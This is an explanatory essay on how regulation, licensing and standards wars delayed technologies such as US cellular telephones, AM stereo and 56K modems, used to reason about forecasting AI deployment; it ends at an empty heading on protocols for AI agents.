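# What Standards Wars and Regulatory Delays Teach About Forecasting AI Deployment

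## How institutions can delay a technology that works

A forecast of when a technology will arrive can refer to when it first works or to when it is deployed, meaning used by the people or firms it serves. Businesses and governments usually care about deployment, which can come years later. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, dates workable cellular telephones to the early 1970s, but nobody in the United States could subscribe to cellular service until 1983.

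Part of the gap between a technology working and being widely used is ordinary work, such as building factories and training staff. Another part comes from institutions, as when a regulator has not yet freed the radio frequencies, rival manufacturers cannot agree on a design, or no court has settled who pays when the product injures somebody. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how large this gap will be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes one camp that expects approvals, liability and organisational change to slow adoption however capable the systems become, and another that expects sufficiently capable systems to solve their own deployment problems. Older technologies cannot settle that dispute, because none of them could help solve their own deployment problems, but they do show how the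 delays arise and how long they have lasted.

### Three clocks

The readiness clock stops at technical readiness, the date when a technology works well enough for someone to sell or use it, whether or not they have permission. That date is hard to determine. *Success factors for standards during the technology life cycle* (van de Kaa and de Vries, 2025) uses Suarez's earlier five-phase scheme. The first phase is research, the second begins with a working prototype, the third with a commercial launch, the fourth when a front runner emerges, and the fifth when one design dominates. Technical readiness falls somewhere between the prototype and the launch. Nobody announces it, so a historian has to choose a year and justify the choice.

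The permission clock stops when the law and everyone who controls a resource the technology needs allow its sale and use. The rollout clock runs from the first lawful sale until the intended users are using the technology. How long that takes depends on price, training, trust and factory capacity.

A firm can apply for a licence while its engineers are still at work. If both processes start together, a five-year approval adds no delay when the engineering takes six years. The last requirement to be met sets the deployment date.

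Some products need almost no permission to launch. OpenAI needed no licence for ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. The AI company Anthropic (2025) reports that 40 percent of US employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023, and that AI reached adoption levels in two years that took the internet about five. Anthropic attributes this speed to the fact that the software runs on equipment people already own and can be used by anyone who can type. Adoption was still uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put use above half the population in some countries and probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A chatbot's fast rollout is also weak evidence about products that do need a licence, because it doesn't show how long licensing will take.

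### Why readers mistake one date for another

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The combined answer was a 50 percent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. This forecast covers only the readiness clock. Anyone who cites 2047 as the year when machines will be doing all the work is assuming, probably without noticing, that the other two clocks add no delay.

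The mistake is easy to make because people repeat the forecast year without the instruction in the questionnaire. Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Engineers know most about whether a technology can work, so people ask them about that. A well-known estimate by Frey and Osborne put 47 percent of jobs at risk of automation. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) notes that the figure rested on a small panel of machine-learning experts, who judged which of 70 jobs were completely automatable in 2013. Whether employers would buy the machines was a separate question, and much of the later research on the economics of AI assumed that they would.

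A forecast that combines technology, regulation and consumer demand but gives only the total delay does not show how much each contributes. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) rightly treats the three as separate influences, but its slow scenario combines low investment, fragmented law and distrustful buyers. In that scenario, cars that can drive themselves everywhere reach the market only after 2050, and a reader cannot tell from that date how many years sooner they would arrive under better law.

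### Four ways institutions add time

**Allocating a scarce resource.** Some technologies need a resource that somebody else already holds. Radio services need spectrum, and two transmitters on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. Governments therefore allocate spectrum by deciding which frequencies may serve which uses, then assign licences to particular stations or companies. In the United States, for example, the band from 88 to 108 megahertz is allocated to FM radio. Since most usable spectrum is already occupied, a new service usually requires moving an old one. *Commercial Spectrum* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, examined six such moves and found that they took between 7 and 15 years. It attributes the delays to a rulemaking process partly fixed by statute, resistance from existing users, awkward coordination between the two agencies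 that manage the airwaves, and concerns about interference from neighbouring bands, which is the only physical problem among the four.

**Settling a standard.** A standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or lets a judge test them in the same way. A standards war occurs when makers back incompatible specifications for the same job. *Waging a Standards War*, a chapter of the book *Information Rules*, lists three possible outcomes: a truce, a duopoly or a fight to the death. Buyers can react before the war ends. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, cite evidence that the mere announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD, presumably because people feared owning the losing format.

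Instead of fighting a standards war, firms can negotiate in a committee, follow a dominant company or a government that imposes its choice, or build converters between the rival designs. Theory suggests that committees reach a common standard more often than standards wars do, but take longer.

**Granting permits.** A US telephone company has typically had to apply to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and to state regulators before offering a new service, whereas a cereal maker only has to persuade shops to stock a new cereal. Hausman argues that competitors can take part in the application process and have an incentive to raise objections, which the regulator must then sort through.

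Permit rules can also reduce the number of products that companies submit for approval. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* compares telephone services in Indiana under rate-of-return regulation, in which the state limits a company's profit on its investment, with services under a lighter regime. Under the lighter rules, expected approval delays nearly vanished, and the company created new services at three times the old rate. Records of approval times would leave out the services that companies never proposed.

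Uncertainty about who is liable when a product causes harm can delay its adoption even when no official has refused it. If it is unclear whether the hospital, the doctor or the software company would pay for a tumour missed by a diagnostic program, a hospital may well wait until somebody else finds out. But courts make much of this law by deciding actual cases, which arise only after a hospital has used the program and a patient has been harmed, so the uncertainty remains if every hospital waits.

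### Why everyone can wait for everyone else

A small game shows how sensible firms end up in that position. Two firms must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to adopt a new format for exchanging orders. If both adopt, each gains 5. If only one adopts, it loses 2 on equipment it cannot use, and the other gets 0. If neither adopts, both get 0. In the table, firm 1's result comes first.

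| | Firm 2 adopts | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 adopts** | 5, 5 | −2, 0 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both firms adopt, neither will quit, because quitting would reduce its payoff from 5 to 0. If neither adopts, neither will start, because adopting alone would reduce its payoff from 0 to −2. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no firm gains by changing course alone. If only one firm adopts, the outcome does not last, because the adopter would rather quit and the other firm would rather join.

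"Neither adopts" is a coordination failure. Everyone would gain if all adopted, but nobody gains by adopting first, so nobody does, even though the format works.

Suppose a firm gains 5 from adopting a technology if another firm also adopts it, and loses 2 if the other doesn't. If the firm puts the chance that the other will adopt at *p*, adopting is worth 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 2/7, or about 29 percent. This threshold is fairly easy to meet with two firms but harder when the gain depends on more of them. If the gain requires nine other firms to adopt, and a firm thinks each is 85 percent likely to do so independently of the rest, the chance that all nine adopt is 0.85⁹, or about 23 percent, so the firm waits. Ten firms can therefore all wait even though each thinks every other firm is likely to adopt.

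Better engineering does not necessarily get the firms to adopt. If the joint gain in the two-firm game doubles from 5 to 10, a firm needs to be only 17 percent confident that the other will adopt, rather than 29 percent, but "neither adopts" remains stable as long as a lone adopter loses money. A subsidy of 3 to anyone who adopts alone turns a loss of 2 into a gain of 1, which makes adopting profitable whatever the other firm does. A forecast based only on product quality would miss this effect, since the subsidy doesn't change the product.

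The game is a simplified version of a network effect, in which a product is worth more to each user as more people use compatible ones. The usual example is the telephone, whose early subscribers bought when the network was worth least. A network of *n* subscribers has ½*n*(*n* − 1) possible pairs, a formula that van de Kaa and de Vries use for the value of a mobile network. Ten subscribers make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the connections. The value doesn't necessarily quadruple, because most people never call most other people.

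In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analyzed when this traps an industry in an old standard after a better one has appeared. They found that the industry switches if firms have identical preferences and complete information. The two-firm game illustrates why, once the firms move in turn. Firm 2, seeing that firm 1 has adopted, compares 5 with 0 and adopts too. Firm 1 can predict this, so it can safely adopt first. But if firm 1 is unsure that firm 2 would gain, it must again guess whether *p* exceeds 2/7. Farrell and Saloner called the resulting failure to switch "excess inertia".

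Existing users can lengthen the delay. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) considers a change that has to happen gradually. The first people to switch are temporarily incompatible with almost everyone else, so they bear more than their share of the burden of the transition. The paper also allows for the opposite error, "excess momentum", in which a rush to the new standard strands people who were well served by the old one. Network effects can therefore make adoption too fast or too slow, and a forecaster who knows only that they are strong can't tell whether to move the predicted date earlier or later.

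In a standards war, the firms also disagree about which design to adopt. Farrell and Simcoe describe two firms, each with its own design. Both firms do better by agreeing on either design than by staying incompatible, but the firm whose design wins gets a bonus. When the bonus is small, almost any way of choosing works. As it grows, each firm has more reason to hold out for its own design, and customers have to wait until the firms agree.

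### Slip and institutional delay

Slip is the gap between the forecast date and the actual date, whatever its cause. Institutional delay is the time that rules, permits, standards or a failure to coordinate add between technical readiness and deployment.

Suppose a forecaster expected a device to be in use by 2006, but it came into use in 2014, eight years later than forecast. If engineers only got it working in 2010, the first four years of that gap come from misjudging the engineering, and institutions can account for at most the other four. If the makers would have needed a year to build a factory under any rules, institutions delayed the device by three years. That delay would still be three years if the forecaster had correctly predicted 2014.

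Slip can be calculated from two known dates, but institutional delay has to be estimated, because it depends on the year in which people would have used the device if the rules had not been in the way.

Estimates of such delays can vary widely, as they do for voice mail. AT&T, which then ran most of the US telephone system, proposed in the late 1970s to offer voice mail through the network, and asked the FCC for permission in 1981. The FCC feared that AT&T would use telephone bills to subsidise the new service, and refused to let it run the two together. The court decree that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering such services at all. The bar was lifted in 1988 and the service went on sale in 1990. Hausman puts the delay at about ten years when he counts from the proposal, and at five to seven years when he estimates how much earlier the service would otherwise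 have appeared. Only the shorter estimate measures institutional delay, and it depends on his judgement that the technology was ready by the early 1980s, when the service would have run on a mainframe and, he allows, might have cost customers 50 percent more.

In a comment printed with the paper, Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, objected that Hausman's calculation assumes an earlier decision would have changed nothing else. He suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission partly to push the telephone companies into opening their networks to competitors. That possible benefit matters to whether the delay was worthwhile, but it doesn't make the delay any shorter. His objection to holding everything else constant does affect estimates of the delay's length, because components were getting cheaper. An earlier launch at a much higher price might have brought forward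 the first sale by years and ordinary use by less.

Estimates of how long it takes to make spectrum available depend partly on where the count starts and stops. FCC staff say in *Mobile Broadband* that the process has historically taken six to thirteen years, while CTIA, the mobile industry's trade association, gives an average of thirteen. Fierce Network reports that the counts differ partly because the FCC, in its broadband plan, counted from its first formal order until it granted licences or closed an auction, whereas CTIA wanted to include the time before the order and the time until somebody uses the band. PolicyTracker's *Does it really take 13 years to get access to spectrum?* compares starting points for one band, AWS-3, whose auction closed in 2015. The process took fourteen years counting from a 2001 government report that discussed moving the band, thirteen from a 2002 FCC order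 that cited it, and five from a 2010 national plan that took it up. All three counts start from paperwork rather than from the date when a technology was ready to use the band, so none of them measures institutional delay.

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010) uses something close to a real comparison, which researchers only occasionally find. It covers the work from 1993 to 2003 of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical rules. The group publishes both official standards and unendorsed documents through the same process. Companies have much less reason to fight over a document that binds nobody, so Simcoe used the unendorsed ones to estimate how long a standard would take without the fighting. Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 7.8 more days for a standard. Participation rose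 by 30 points in the 1990s, which comes to about eight months for a typical standard. The estimate could be off because people may choose the unendorsed route for work that was going to be easy anyway. It is still much firmer than any estimate from the voice mail case, which involved one country, one regulator and no comparison group of telephone companies that got permission in 1981.

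## Cellular telephones in the United States, 1968 to 1983

Cellular telephones were a far larger product than voice mail but came before the same regulator, and the participants left a dated record of almost every step. In December 1971 AT&T gave the FCC a design for a cellular network and estimated that it could offer service in about five years, according to Frenkiel (2010), one of the engineers who designed the network. The first commercial system opened in Chicago on 13 October 1983, nearly seven years later than AT&T had estimated. The institutional delay could be shorter or longer than that, depending on when the system was ready, and the engineers who built it give later dates for its readiness than the economists who estimated the cost of the delay.

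### Why the system needed so much spectrum

AT&T had offered telephones in cars since 1946, but few people could get one. A single powerful transmitter covered each city out to as much as 50 miles, and each call tied up its channel across the whole area. Engel recalls in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that when he began working on mobile telephones at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, in 1967, Manhattan had three channels in the main band, enough for three calls at once.

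A cellular system divides a city into small areas called cells, each with its own low-power transmitter. The signal fades within a few miles, so a cell a short distance away can use the same channel for a different call. When a car crosses from one cell to the next, switching equipment moves the call to a new transmitter and a new channel.

The gain depends on how far apart two cells must be before they can share a channel. In Frenkiel's example, an operator has 350 channels and the distance is 4.6 times the radius of a cell. Each group of seven neighbouring cells must then divide the channels, which leaves 50 per cell. Because few people call at once, 50 channels can serve about 1,600 subscribers, and cells with a one-mile radius can serve about 600 subscribers per square mile. Doubling the required distance would increase the group to 28 cells and reduce capacity to about 100 subscribers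 per square mile. The operator can start cheaply with large cells and split them as customers arrive, quadrupling capacity each time the radius is halved.

Even a new system with few customers needs a separate set of channels for each cell in the repeating pattern, so AT&T needed a wide block of spectrum from the start. The FCC had already given the most suitable block to television.

### Fourteen years at the FCC

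On 17 July 1968 the FCC proposed to take back television channels 70 to 83, a total of 84 megahertz (MHz). Broadcasters had barely used these channels, but their association objected, arguing that growth in demand for mobile radio would slow and that the existing congestion came from poor management of the channels mobile users already had. In May 1970 the FCC rejected both arguments in its *First Report and Order and Second Notice of Inquiry* and reallocated 115 MHz to mobile radio, made up of the television channels and some other frequencies.

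Then the mobile users fought over how to divide the spectrum. AT&T wanted a large block for cellular telephones. Taxi firms, police departments and delivery companies wanted more channels for their private dispatch radios. Motorola, the main supplier of dispatch equipment, generally took their side. Some 500 small companies, known as radio carriers, competed with AT&T in the old mobile telephone service and had about half of that service's subscribers. They expected cellular to put them out of business.

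Motorola's engineers argued with AT&T's for years over how efficiently each design used the spectrum. Davis judges in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, a history of the proceeding, that those arguments turned out to be somewhat moot. Motorola also made its case in public, showing about 50 reporters a handheld telephone on 3 April 1973. Invention & Technology's *Hold The Phone* describes the FCC as the real audience, since Motorola hoped to stop it from giving AT&T another monopoly.

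The FCC changed the division three times after 1970.

| Order | Cellular (MHz) | Private radio (MHz) | Other (MHz) | Who could run cellular service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 64 | 40 | 11, air-to-ground | No share set aside for radio carriers |
| 1974 | 40 | 30 | 45, reserve | One telephone company per city |
| 1975 | 40 | 30 | 45, reserve | One carrier of any kind per city |
| 1982 | 20 + 20 | 30 | 45, reserve | One telephone company and one rival per city |

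The 1975 change did not satisfy the radio carriers, who thought only AT&T had the technology to qualify. They and the association of state utility regulators went to court. Wilkey (1976), in *National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission*, wrote for the appeals court that AT&T would probably end up running most cellular systems and that this could seriously harm competition. He upheld the FCC's allocation largely because that harm was still years away, and he left room for a new challenge once it came closer.

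AT&T meanwhile needed permission even to test its system. In July 1975 it applied to build a trial network in Chicago, with a separate test site in Newark for the smallest cells. Motorola and the radio carriers opposed the plan, and the FCC refused it because it would not test production equipment in the smallest cells. The FCC reversed its decision in March 1977. Frenkiel puts the delay at a full year. The Chicago network had ten cells and took its first paying customers on 20 December 1978 (Davis dates the market trial from January 1979). Customers liked the service, but the FCC had still made no final ruling, so the network remained a trial with about 2,000 customers for nearly five more years.

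AT&T proposed a compromise in 1979 that gave each city two systems, one for the local telephone company and one for a radio carrier. The FCC opened a new inquiry in January 1980, adopted the two-system plan in April 1981 and revised it in March 1982, in the order that made commercial service possible. It also required a single technical standard, so that any cellular telephone would work on any system. An industry committee wrote the standard, based largely on AT&T's design, and American buyers never had to guess which design would win. But AT&T estimated that splitting the spectrum, by cutting each system from 64 MHz to 20, raised the cost of serving a subscriber from about $650 to $1,600, not counting the telephone.

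### The queue for licences

After authorizing cellular service, the FCC still had to decide who would offer it in each city. On 7 June 1982 it began accepting applications for the 30 largest markets. It received 194 applications for those markets, 396 for the next 30, and 567 for the 30 after that.

The telephone companies mostly settled their overlapping claims by forming partnerships. Their rivals had no home territories to divide and no history of working together, so the FCC had to choose among them. At first it held comparative hearings, in which each applicant submitted a detailed engineering plan and argued that it was the best. Kwerel and Williams, of the FCC's staff, found in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* that these hearings took an average of two years per market to award the rivals' licences in the top 30 markets.

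The FCC then switched to lotteries, which are quick to draw but make it cheap to apply for something valuable. Companies sprang up to sell ready-made applications. More than 90,000 applications arrived for markets 91 to 305, over 400 per market, many from people who hoped to sell the licence if they won rather than run a telephone network. Kwerel and Williams put the total for all cellular licences at nearly 400,000 applications. Shelves at the FCC's processing centre in Gettysburg broke under the weight. Awarding a licence still took more than a year on average, and over six years passed between the decision to use lotteries and the last draw.

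The queue delayed some places much more than others. Engel recalls that the FCC held the telephone companies back until their rivals were ready. Hausman reports this only in Boston and Washington, and says that elsewhere the telephone companies usually opened a year or two before their rivals. Hausman's account fits the dates better, so in most big cities the queue mainly delayed competition. Licences for AI models would not produce this kind of queue, because approving one model does not use up a frequency that another needs.

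### Putting a price on the delay

Hausman's 1997 paper gives the best-known estimate of what the delay cost. He estimated how much cellular service was worth to the people who eventually bought it, and how much of that value they would have had earlier without the delay.

He began with a demand curve, which relates the price of a service to the number of subscribers. He used confidential data on prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993, covering about 41 percent of the US population. After allowing for income, population, commuting time, state regulation and the year, he found a price elasticity of about −0.5, which means that a 10 percent higher price goes with about 5 percent fewer subscribers.

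The next step uses the "virtual price", the price at which nobody would subscribe. Before a service exists, consumers are in the same position as if it cost that much. Once it goes on sale, each subscriber gains the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. If the demand curve is a straight line, the gains add up to a triangle:

gain = ½ × (virtual price − actual price) × number of subscribers

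The average subscriber paid $48.84 a month, and with Hausman's elasticity the virtual price is about $97 higher. Multiplying half of that $97 by twelve months and 42 million subscribers gives about $24 billion a year. A curved demand line gives about $50 billion, with a standard error of $23 billion.

Hausman raises the lower figure from $24 billion to $31 billion, apparently by mistake. He treats $97 as the virtual price of cellular service and notes that some customers already paid $125. But his $24 billion estimate follows only if $97 is the difference between the virtual price and the actual price. He uses that difference in his voice mail calculation, where an $8 service has a virtual price of $13. If $97 is the difference, the virtual price of cellular service is about $146, and bills of $125 don't justify raising the estimate.

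To estimate the cost of the delay, he supposes that Americans had already had cellular service for ten years by 1983. If as many people had subscribed that year as in 1994, at a price 50 percent higher, the loss for 1983 alone would be $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars. With half as many subscribers, it would be $16.7 billion. He blames the FCC's indecision for a delay of seven to ten years and puts the total cost close to $100 billion, though he does not show a year-by-year calculation.

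In 1991 Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley, writing for the consultancy National Economic Research Associates, had estimated a similar loss of $86 billion. They also assumed a ten-year delay, so the agreement between the two estimates is weak support for either. Both would be too high if the system was not ready in 1973.

Hausman applied the same method to voice mail, using prices and sales from 18 states between 1991 and 1994. He valued it at $1.27 billion a year, with a range of $480 million to $2.1 billion depending on the shape of the demand curve. Voice mail was worth much less than cellular service partly because it had fewer users and cost $8 a month rather than $49. Demand for it was also more sensitive to price, with an elasticity of −1.6, presumably because customers could buy an answering machine instead.

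Ariel Pakes, one of two economists who commented on the paper in print, had little confidence in its statistical model, which left out competing products such as ordinary telephone calls. He accepted the lower estimate anyway, reasoning from common sense that the business user who most valued a cellular telephone would surely pay more than $100 a month for it. He also pointed out that Hausman had counted only the losses to consumers. Companies lost profits too, and some inventors may have given up on products they expected the FCC to hold back.

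Gregory Rosston, the FCC economist, disputed the assumption that an early service would have been only 50 percent more expensive. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so the difference would have been far larger. He also noted that the FCC's 1974 and 1975 plans would have given each city one operator, while its 1981 plan gave each city two, so competition made up for some of what consumers lost by waiting.

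Rosston's objection about handsets is the most serious. Subscriber numbers grew by 25 to 35 percent a year and reached 42 million at the end of 1996, which implies roughly 25 million in 1994. In Hausman's most cautious case, therefore, about 12 million Americans would have been using cellular telephones in 1983. The actual service opened that year and did not reach one million subscribers until 1987. However, an earlier start would also have meant more subscribers in later years such as 1985 and 1990, and an estimate of the loss in 1983 leaves them out. The $100 billion estimate is good evidence that the delay was expensive, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

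### When the system was ready

Hausman's starting date is the early 1970s, but Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley are more exact. They argue, in a passage quoted in Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, that the FCC could have issued licences in 1972 and that systems could have been running in 1973.

Neither the FCC nor AT&T expected cellular service to be ready in the early 1970s. In 1970 the FCC thought that equipment for these frequencies would take several years to develop. Engel remembers doubts inside Bell Laboratories at about that time over whether the system would work at all. A cellular telephone had to switch among some 800 channels, while mobile radios of the day used a separate heated crystal for each channel. It also needed a small computer inside it, and the first microprocessors were only just appearing in laboratories. At the end of 1971, AT&T estimated that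 service would begin around the end of 1976. In 1976 Wilkey wrote that cellular systems were at least three years from operation. Motorola's 1973 telephone was a real advance, but cellular service also required a network that could pass thousands of calls between cells.

Cellular technology was ready by December 1978 at the latest, when the Chicago network began serving paying customers full time. That network worked well enough to sell, although Davis records that a new system designed for commercial operation replaced it in October 1983. Without the year lost over permission for the trial, the same network might have been running by late 1977, or by late 1976 if AT&T's original estimate was right. Counting to October 1983, the institutional delay was therefore between just under five years and just under seven. Hausman's estimate of seven to ten years overlaps with this range only at its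 low end, and ten years doesn't fit the engineering record.

Most of that record comes from Bell Laboratories engineers, who had reason to say that their own work went smoothly and the regulator held it up, so it helps to compare the United States with other countries. Davis notes that Japan and the Nordic countries already had operating systems by June 1982, when the FCC had only begun to accept applications. Japan's service had opened in Tokyo in December 1979 and the Nordic one in 1981. The United States was almost four years behind Japan.

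Engel calls it a thirteen-year delay that happened only in the United States, and says other countries quickly built the design AT&T had made public in its 1971 filing, but the first of them took eight years. If cellular service had been ready to sell in 1973, somebody outside the FCC's reach would probably have sold it well before 1979. The comparison is imperfect, because Japan's telephone monopoly and the Nordic governments had procedures of their own, and a country copying a published design starts behind its inventor. Still, it suggests a shorter institutional delay than either American estimate assumes, perhaps four to six years.

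The claim in Reason's title, that Americans could have had cellphones four decades earlier, is much weaker. The FCC did turn AT&T down in 1947 and leave television channels empty for years. But Frenkiel, who disliked the FCC's delays, says the 1940s proposals were well ahead of their time and needed computing technology that took another quarter of a century to arrive.

The delay would have been longer if AT&T had waited for the rules before doing the engineering. It started full-scale development in 1971 without any assurance of a licence, so development and the regulatory process overlapped for several years. A smaller company could hardly have taken that risk. If AT&T had begun only after the 1982 order and again needed five years, service would have started in about 1987.

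### The forecast that was forty times too small

AT&T's forecasters expected cellular service to arrive sooner than it did, and they greatly underestimated how many people would want it. Hausman reports that at about the time of AT&T's break-up, the company predicted roughly 1 million cellular subscribers in 1999. There were already 42 million at the end of 1996. Reason reports that in 1980 the consultancy McKinsey forecast for AT&T that Americans would have 900,000 cellular telephones by 2000, when the actual number was above 109 million. Both reports may describe the same forecast.

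The Chicago trial had paying customers, but it still led analysts to underestimate demand. They concluded from it that about 2 percent of the population might subscribe, but by the end of 1996 the share was 16 percent. The trial could measure demand only for a telephone installed in a car at late-1970s prices, which is not what most people eventually bought.

The low forecast also made the delay seem less costly. By Hausman's straight-line method, a cellular service with 1 million subscribers is worth a little under $600 million a year to them, while one with 42 million is worth $24 billion. Anyone in Washington who believed AT&T's forecast in the early 1980s would have estimated the cost of another year of hearings at about one-fortieth of what an established service turned out to be worth each year.

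## Standards wars: AM stereo, 56K modems and protocols for AI agents

In March 1982 the FCC issued cellular rules that made a single technical standard compulsory. The same month, it let AM radio stations choose among five companies' incompatible systems for broadcasting in stereo. The United States did not get an official AM stereo standard until 1993, when most listeners had already moved to FM.

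Modem makers began a similar fight in 1997 and settled it in about a year. In 2025 Google and IBM each had a design for connecting AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by using other software), and they merged the two within months. All three technologies worked, so engineering explains little of the difference in how long the fights lasted.

### AM stereo: sixteen years from inquiry to standard

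A stereo station has to send separate left and right channels without spoiling reception on older radios, which play a single channel. Feldman (1982) explained in *Audio* magazine how the five designs did this. The strength of the radio wave carried the sum of the two channels, as in ordinary AM, while small shifts in the wave's phase or frequency carried the difference between them. A stereo radio recovered the left channel by adding the two signals and the right by subtracting them. Each design encoded the difference in its own way, so a radio built for one could not normally play another in stereo.

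In 1958 and 1959, the inventor Leonard Kahn and the manufacturers Philco and RCA asked the FCC to permit AM stereo. The FCC refused in 1961 because it saw little public demand and considered AM stereo technically harder than FM stereo, which it approved that year. FM's better sound then drew listeners away from AM. AM had 70 percent of the radio audience in 1973, according to *FCC Policy and AM Stereo* (Huff, 1988), and FM had caught up by 1979.

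The FCC reopened the question of AM stereo in June 1977. In April 1980 the commissioners voted 4 to 2 for Magnavox's design, relying on a points table. The losing companies objected, and the FCC's own staff conceded that they could not fully defend the choice. The FCC withdrew its choice in July and published new scores, then a third set with its final decision.

| Design | First scores, 1980 | Revised scores, 1980 | Final scores, 1982 |
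|---|---|---|---|
| Magnavox | 73 | 51 | 76 |
| Belar | 71 | 41 | 58 |
| Motorola | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Harris | 63 | 50 | 72 |
| Kahn | 59 | 51 | 65 |

Magnavox went from first to 16 points behind Motorola and back to first. The FCC cited these changes as a reason not to choose a system. The companies had tested their systems by different procedures, the weights depended on the analyst, and the totals were close. The FCC also worried about giving one patent holder a monopoly. Kahn and the networks ABC and NBC wanted the market to decide, partly because they thought the FCC had already caused enough delay. Commissioner James Quello accepted the decision but was "appalled" that the FCC had taken five years "to decide that it cannot decide this issue".

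The FCC acknowledged that the market might choose no AM stereo system, and said this would make it obvious that consumers did not want stereo. That inference was wrong, because a coordination failure can produce the same result even when consumers want stereo.

Feldman saw within months that broadcasters could wait for receiver makers to choose a system while receiver makers waited for broadcasters. Sony, Sharp, JVC and several other Japanese manufacturers were already holding back. The industry estimated that it could sell five million AM stereo receivers in 1983 if there were a single system. The FCC's *AM Stereo Broadcasting*, a short official chronology, confirms that neither side wanted to invest in a system that might lose. Kahn and Motorola also spent years suing each other while the other three systems faded.

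Congress ended the contest with a law, signed on 27 October 1992, that gave the FCC a year to adopt one standard. According to the National Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Adopts Single Standard for AM Stereo Broadcasting*, the FCC chose Motorola's C-QUAM system on 25 October 1993, two days before the deadline. By then 591 stations used Motorola's system, 37 used Harris's and fewer than 20 used Kahn's. Together they made up about 13 percent of AM stations, based on the total of 4,906 that Taylor (2024) gives for early 1996 in *AM Radio in Retreat*.

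Receivers had spread further than stations. Manufacturers had sold 24 million radios with Motorola's system, though that averages only about two million a year since 1982, well below the industry's hopes for 1983 alone. Listeners had little influence on the result. General Electric had warned the FCC of this before its 1982 decision, reasoning that a station has to transmit before anyone can receive. When a complaint objected that car buyers had never been offered anything except Motorola's system, the FCC replied in its *Supplemental Order* (1994) that carmakers had anticipated what their customers would prefer.

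AM stereo technology was ready by 1980 at the latest, when National Semiconductor had a decoder chip ready for market. The FCC's indecision took about two more years, and the standards war took another eleven. Those thirteen years measure only the delay to an agreed standard, and few stations offered AM stereo even in 1993.

An earlier standard would probably not have saved AM. FM had caught up with AM before anyone could buy an AM stereo radio, and it held 70 percent of the audience by 1985. The FCC expected listeners who cared most about sound to prefer FM, though many who answered its 1977 inquiry thought AM could become a high-fidelity medium. AM's best remaining market was drivers, who lost FM signals as they travelled, and the 10 to 15 percent of Americans who could not receive FM stereo in 1979. Because of the standards war, AM lost that smaller market and perhaps declined faster for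 some years.

### 56K modems: about a year

A modem turns a computer's data into sounds that a telephone line can carry. In the mid-1990s the fastest ordinary modems ran at 33.6 kilobits per second. Internet service providers, the companies that customers dialled to get online, could connect to the telephone network digitally, which removed one conversion between digital and analogue signals. Engineers used this to raise the download speed to a nominal 56 kilobits per second. The customer's modem and the provider's equipment had to use the same design, or the call fell back to the older speed.

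Two 56K modem designs reached the market almost simultaneously in early 1997. The modem maker 3Com sold X2, whose developer it acquired that year, and the chipmakers Rockwell and Lucent backed K56flex. *Adoption Delay in a Standards War* (Rysman, 2003) describes the two as identical in performance, so buyers could not simply pick the better one.

*Coordination versus differentiation in a standards war* (Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, 2006) examines which 56K modem design internet providers chose. Customers wanted a provider they could reach with a local call, so providers competed mainly within local calling areas. The paper found that providers were less likely to adopt a design when more of their competitors had adopted it. Local tastes are an unlikely explanation, because providers in a town that preferred X2 would have tended to choose the same design.

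The reason is competition for customers. Suppose a town has two providers and 1,000 people with fast modems, half of each type, and the first provider supports X2. If the second also picks X2, the two must compete for the same 500 people, probably by cutting prices. The second provider therefore picks K56flex, which gives it the other 500 to itself. If providers elsewhere reason the same way, roughly half the country's providers end up with each standard.

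Each internet provider gained when its rival chose a different modem standard, unlike the two firms in the game about a format for exchanging orders, which each gained when the other made the same choice. Better information about rivals' plans would therefore not have produced agreement. Greenstein and Rysman (2004), in *Coordination costs and standard setting*, argue that the usual model of a standards war is misleading for 56K. One likely reason is that a modem owner needed only one compatible provider nearby, not other people with the same modem.

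Consumers still had reason to wait, because the wrong modem would limit their choice of provider. In one equilibrium of Rysman's model, firms split between the standards to avoid competing directly, and consumers put off buying. With only one standard, everyone adopts immediately, which he says matches what happened with 56K.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, ended the deadlock with a compromise design, V.90, which its members agreed on in February 1998 and formally approved that September. Measured from the first sales in early 1997, customers who held off until the agreement waited about 12 months, and those who held off until formal approval waited about 18. The average delay across all users was shorter because many people bought X2 or K56flex modems and had the extra speed wherever their provider supported it.

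Even 12 months may overstate the delay the war caused, because that figure assumes a single design could have been on sale in early 1997. If the companies had gone to the ITU before selling anything, the committee might have needed most of that year, and nobody would have had a fast modem in the meantime. Selling first also gave the negotiators information, since both camps could probably see from the evenly divided market that neither was about to win.

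### Protocols for AI agents

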